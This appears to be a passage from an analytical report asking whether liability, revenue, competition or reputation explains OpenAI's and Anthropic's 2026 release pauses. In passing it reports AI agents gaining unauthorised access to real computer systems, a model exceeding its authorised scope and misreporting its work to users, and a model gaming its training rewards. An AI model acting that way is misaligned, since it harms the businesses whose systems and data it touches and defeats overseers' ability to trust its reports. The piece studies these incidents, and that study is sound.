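On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations may have claims against OpenAI. Any such claims would be a much better test of liability than the pauses.

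### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). No outside incident involving this model has come to light. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done.

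This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a planned release because of a test result. It is evidence against liability as the main influence on OpenAI, because there was no victim to compensate, although the company may have wanted to avoid having one. It is also evidence against the simplest versions of the revenue and competition explanations, since OpenAI postponed a product while Anthropic was competing for the same customers.

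The loss was probably modest, because GPT-6.1 was an update to a model customers already had. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. In the earlier illustration of a delayed Anthropic model, the loss was small when most customers kept using the older model.

The faults would also have hurt customers. A business may lose data if its agent exceeds its instructions, and may not find out if the agent misreports its work. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to withhold a model that its customers could not trust. A model that served customers well but endangered other people would better test the company's concern for outsiders.

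Reputation may have contributed too. The decision came within days of the September pause, when OpenAI would have faced harsh criticism for releasing a model that had failed safety tests. Its planned listing is a less likely motive, since Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has put it off until next year. But OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25tn, and investors could have wanted either caution or faster growth.

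OpenAI released the replacement days before Anthropic's listing and advertised that it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI may have wanted to win over customers or investors before its rival listed, or the timing may be a coincidence.

### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another on 4 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

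By the end of August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic's new rules for testers did not apply to customers using models with the usual safeguards, so sales continued.

Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on its models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both weaknesses in earlier system cards. Like OpenAI, it continued the work after documenting the weaknesses and stopped when it discovered that they had caused real damage.

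Anthropic was slow to make that discovery. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Managers can only pause in response to harm they know about, so the delay before July shows a failure to look rather than a decision to accept the damage.

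The disclosure itself fits poorly with the liability explanation, because Anthropic seems to have reported harm that nobody else had traced to it, which made claims more likely. But it was due to file a prospectus three months later, and investors can sue over an important omission. In that prospectus it warned that its agents could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The share sale may therefore have given Anthropic a legal reason to be honest as well as a reputational one.

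That image was worth a lot of money to Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3bn in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the company also warned investors that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, Boston 25 News reports, so its visible caution could not protect it completely.

Some of Anthropic's precautions came before the bad publicity. In February, it discarded three days of training after the model learned to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

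This spring work is good evidence that Anthropic would slow down without a public scandal. Stopping new features also delays sales, which a company interested only in revenue would not choose. However, Anthropic published this account after the incidents, when it had a reason to emphasise its earlier efforts. It also gave a commercial reason for the work, which was that its models had become valuable targets for thieves.

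The summer pause may have cost even less than it seems. Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so it could have used computers freed from training to serve paying customers, if it was able to switch them. But it would not always be short of capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic will owe SpaceX's AI unit about $3.1bn a month once all the promised capacity arrives, which it expected in December.

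Competition may explain why Anthropic's pauses were short and narrow. In the August post, Anthropic distinguished decisions that one company can make about its own work from an industry-wide slowdown, which it said would need coordination with governments. In a September follow-up, it admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, and cited this as one reason for a coordinated slowdown. Tests that can miss the problem also give a company a reason to slow down alone, but Anthropic proposed the larger slowdown only as a coordinated step.

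### Which explanations survive

The table summarises how well each explanation fits. The managers' own judgement fits every case, partly because it rules out little. Any release can look like an honest judgement if outsiders can't see the estimates behind it.

| Explanation | Release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's pauses | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Anthropic's halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or capped liability | Doubtful, as there was no victim | Fits the first pause, but not the second | Mostly against | Doubtful, as Anthropic reported untraced harm |
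| Revenue | Fits | Fits, as sales continued | Slightly against | Fits the summer, but not the spring |
| Competition | Slightly against | Doubtful for the first, slightly against for the second | Against, unless the faults would have cost it customers | Fits |
| Benefits judged greater than risks | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Reputation or a share sale | Doubtful | Fits, especially the second | Doubtful | Fits the summer, but not the spring |

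For Astra, the most useful documents would be the original release schedule and any pass mark that OpenAI set for the safeguards before testing them. They would show whether the danger actually delayed the release, and whether any test result could have delayed it further.

Minutes of OpenAI's meetings about its pauses would show whether managers discussed lawsuits, press coverage or the chance of another attack. A forecast of the sales lost by waiting to release GPT-6.1 would show how much revenue OpenAI thought it was giving up. Results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would show whether the replacement was safer.

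Anthropic could clarify its case by publishing how much of its training it paused and when each part resumed. Messages from April would show why it froze its training tasks and whether it expected anyone outside the company to hear about the freeze.

Some of these records may come out. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy organisations are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could obtain internal documents, as DuPont's neighbours did. OpenAI will also have to publish a prospectus if it lists next year.
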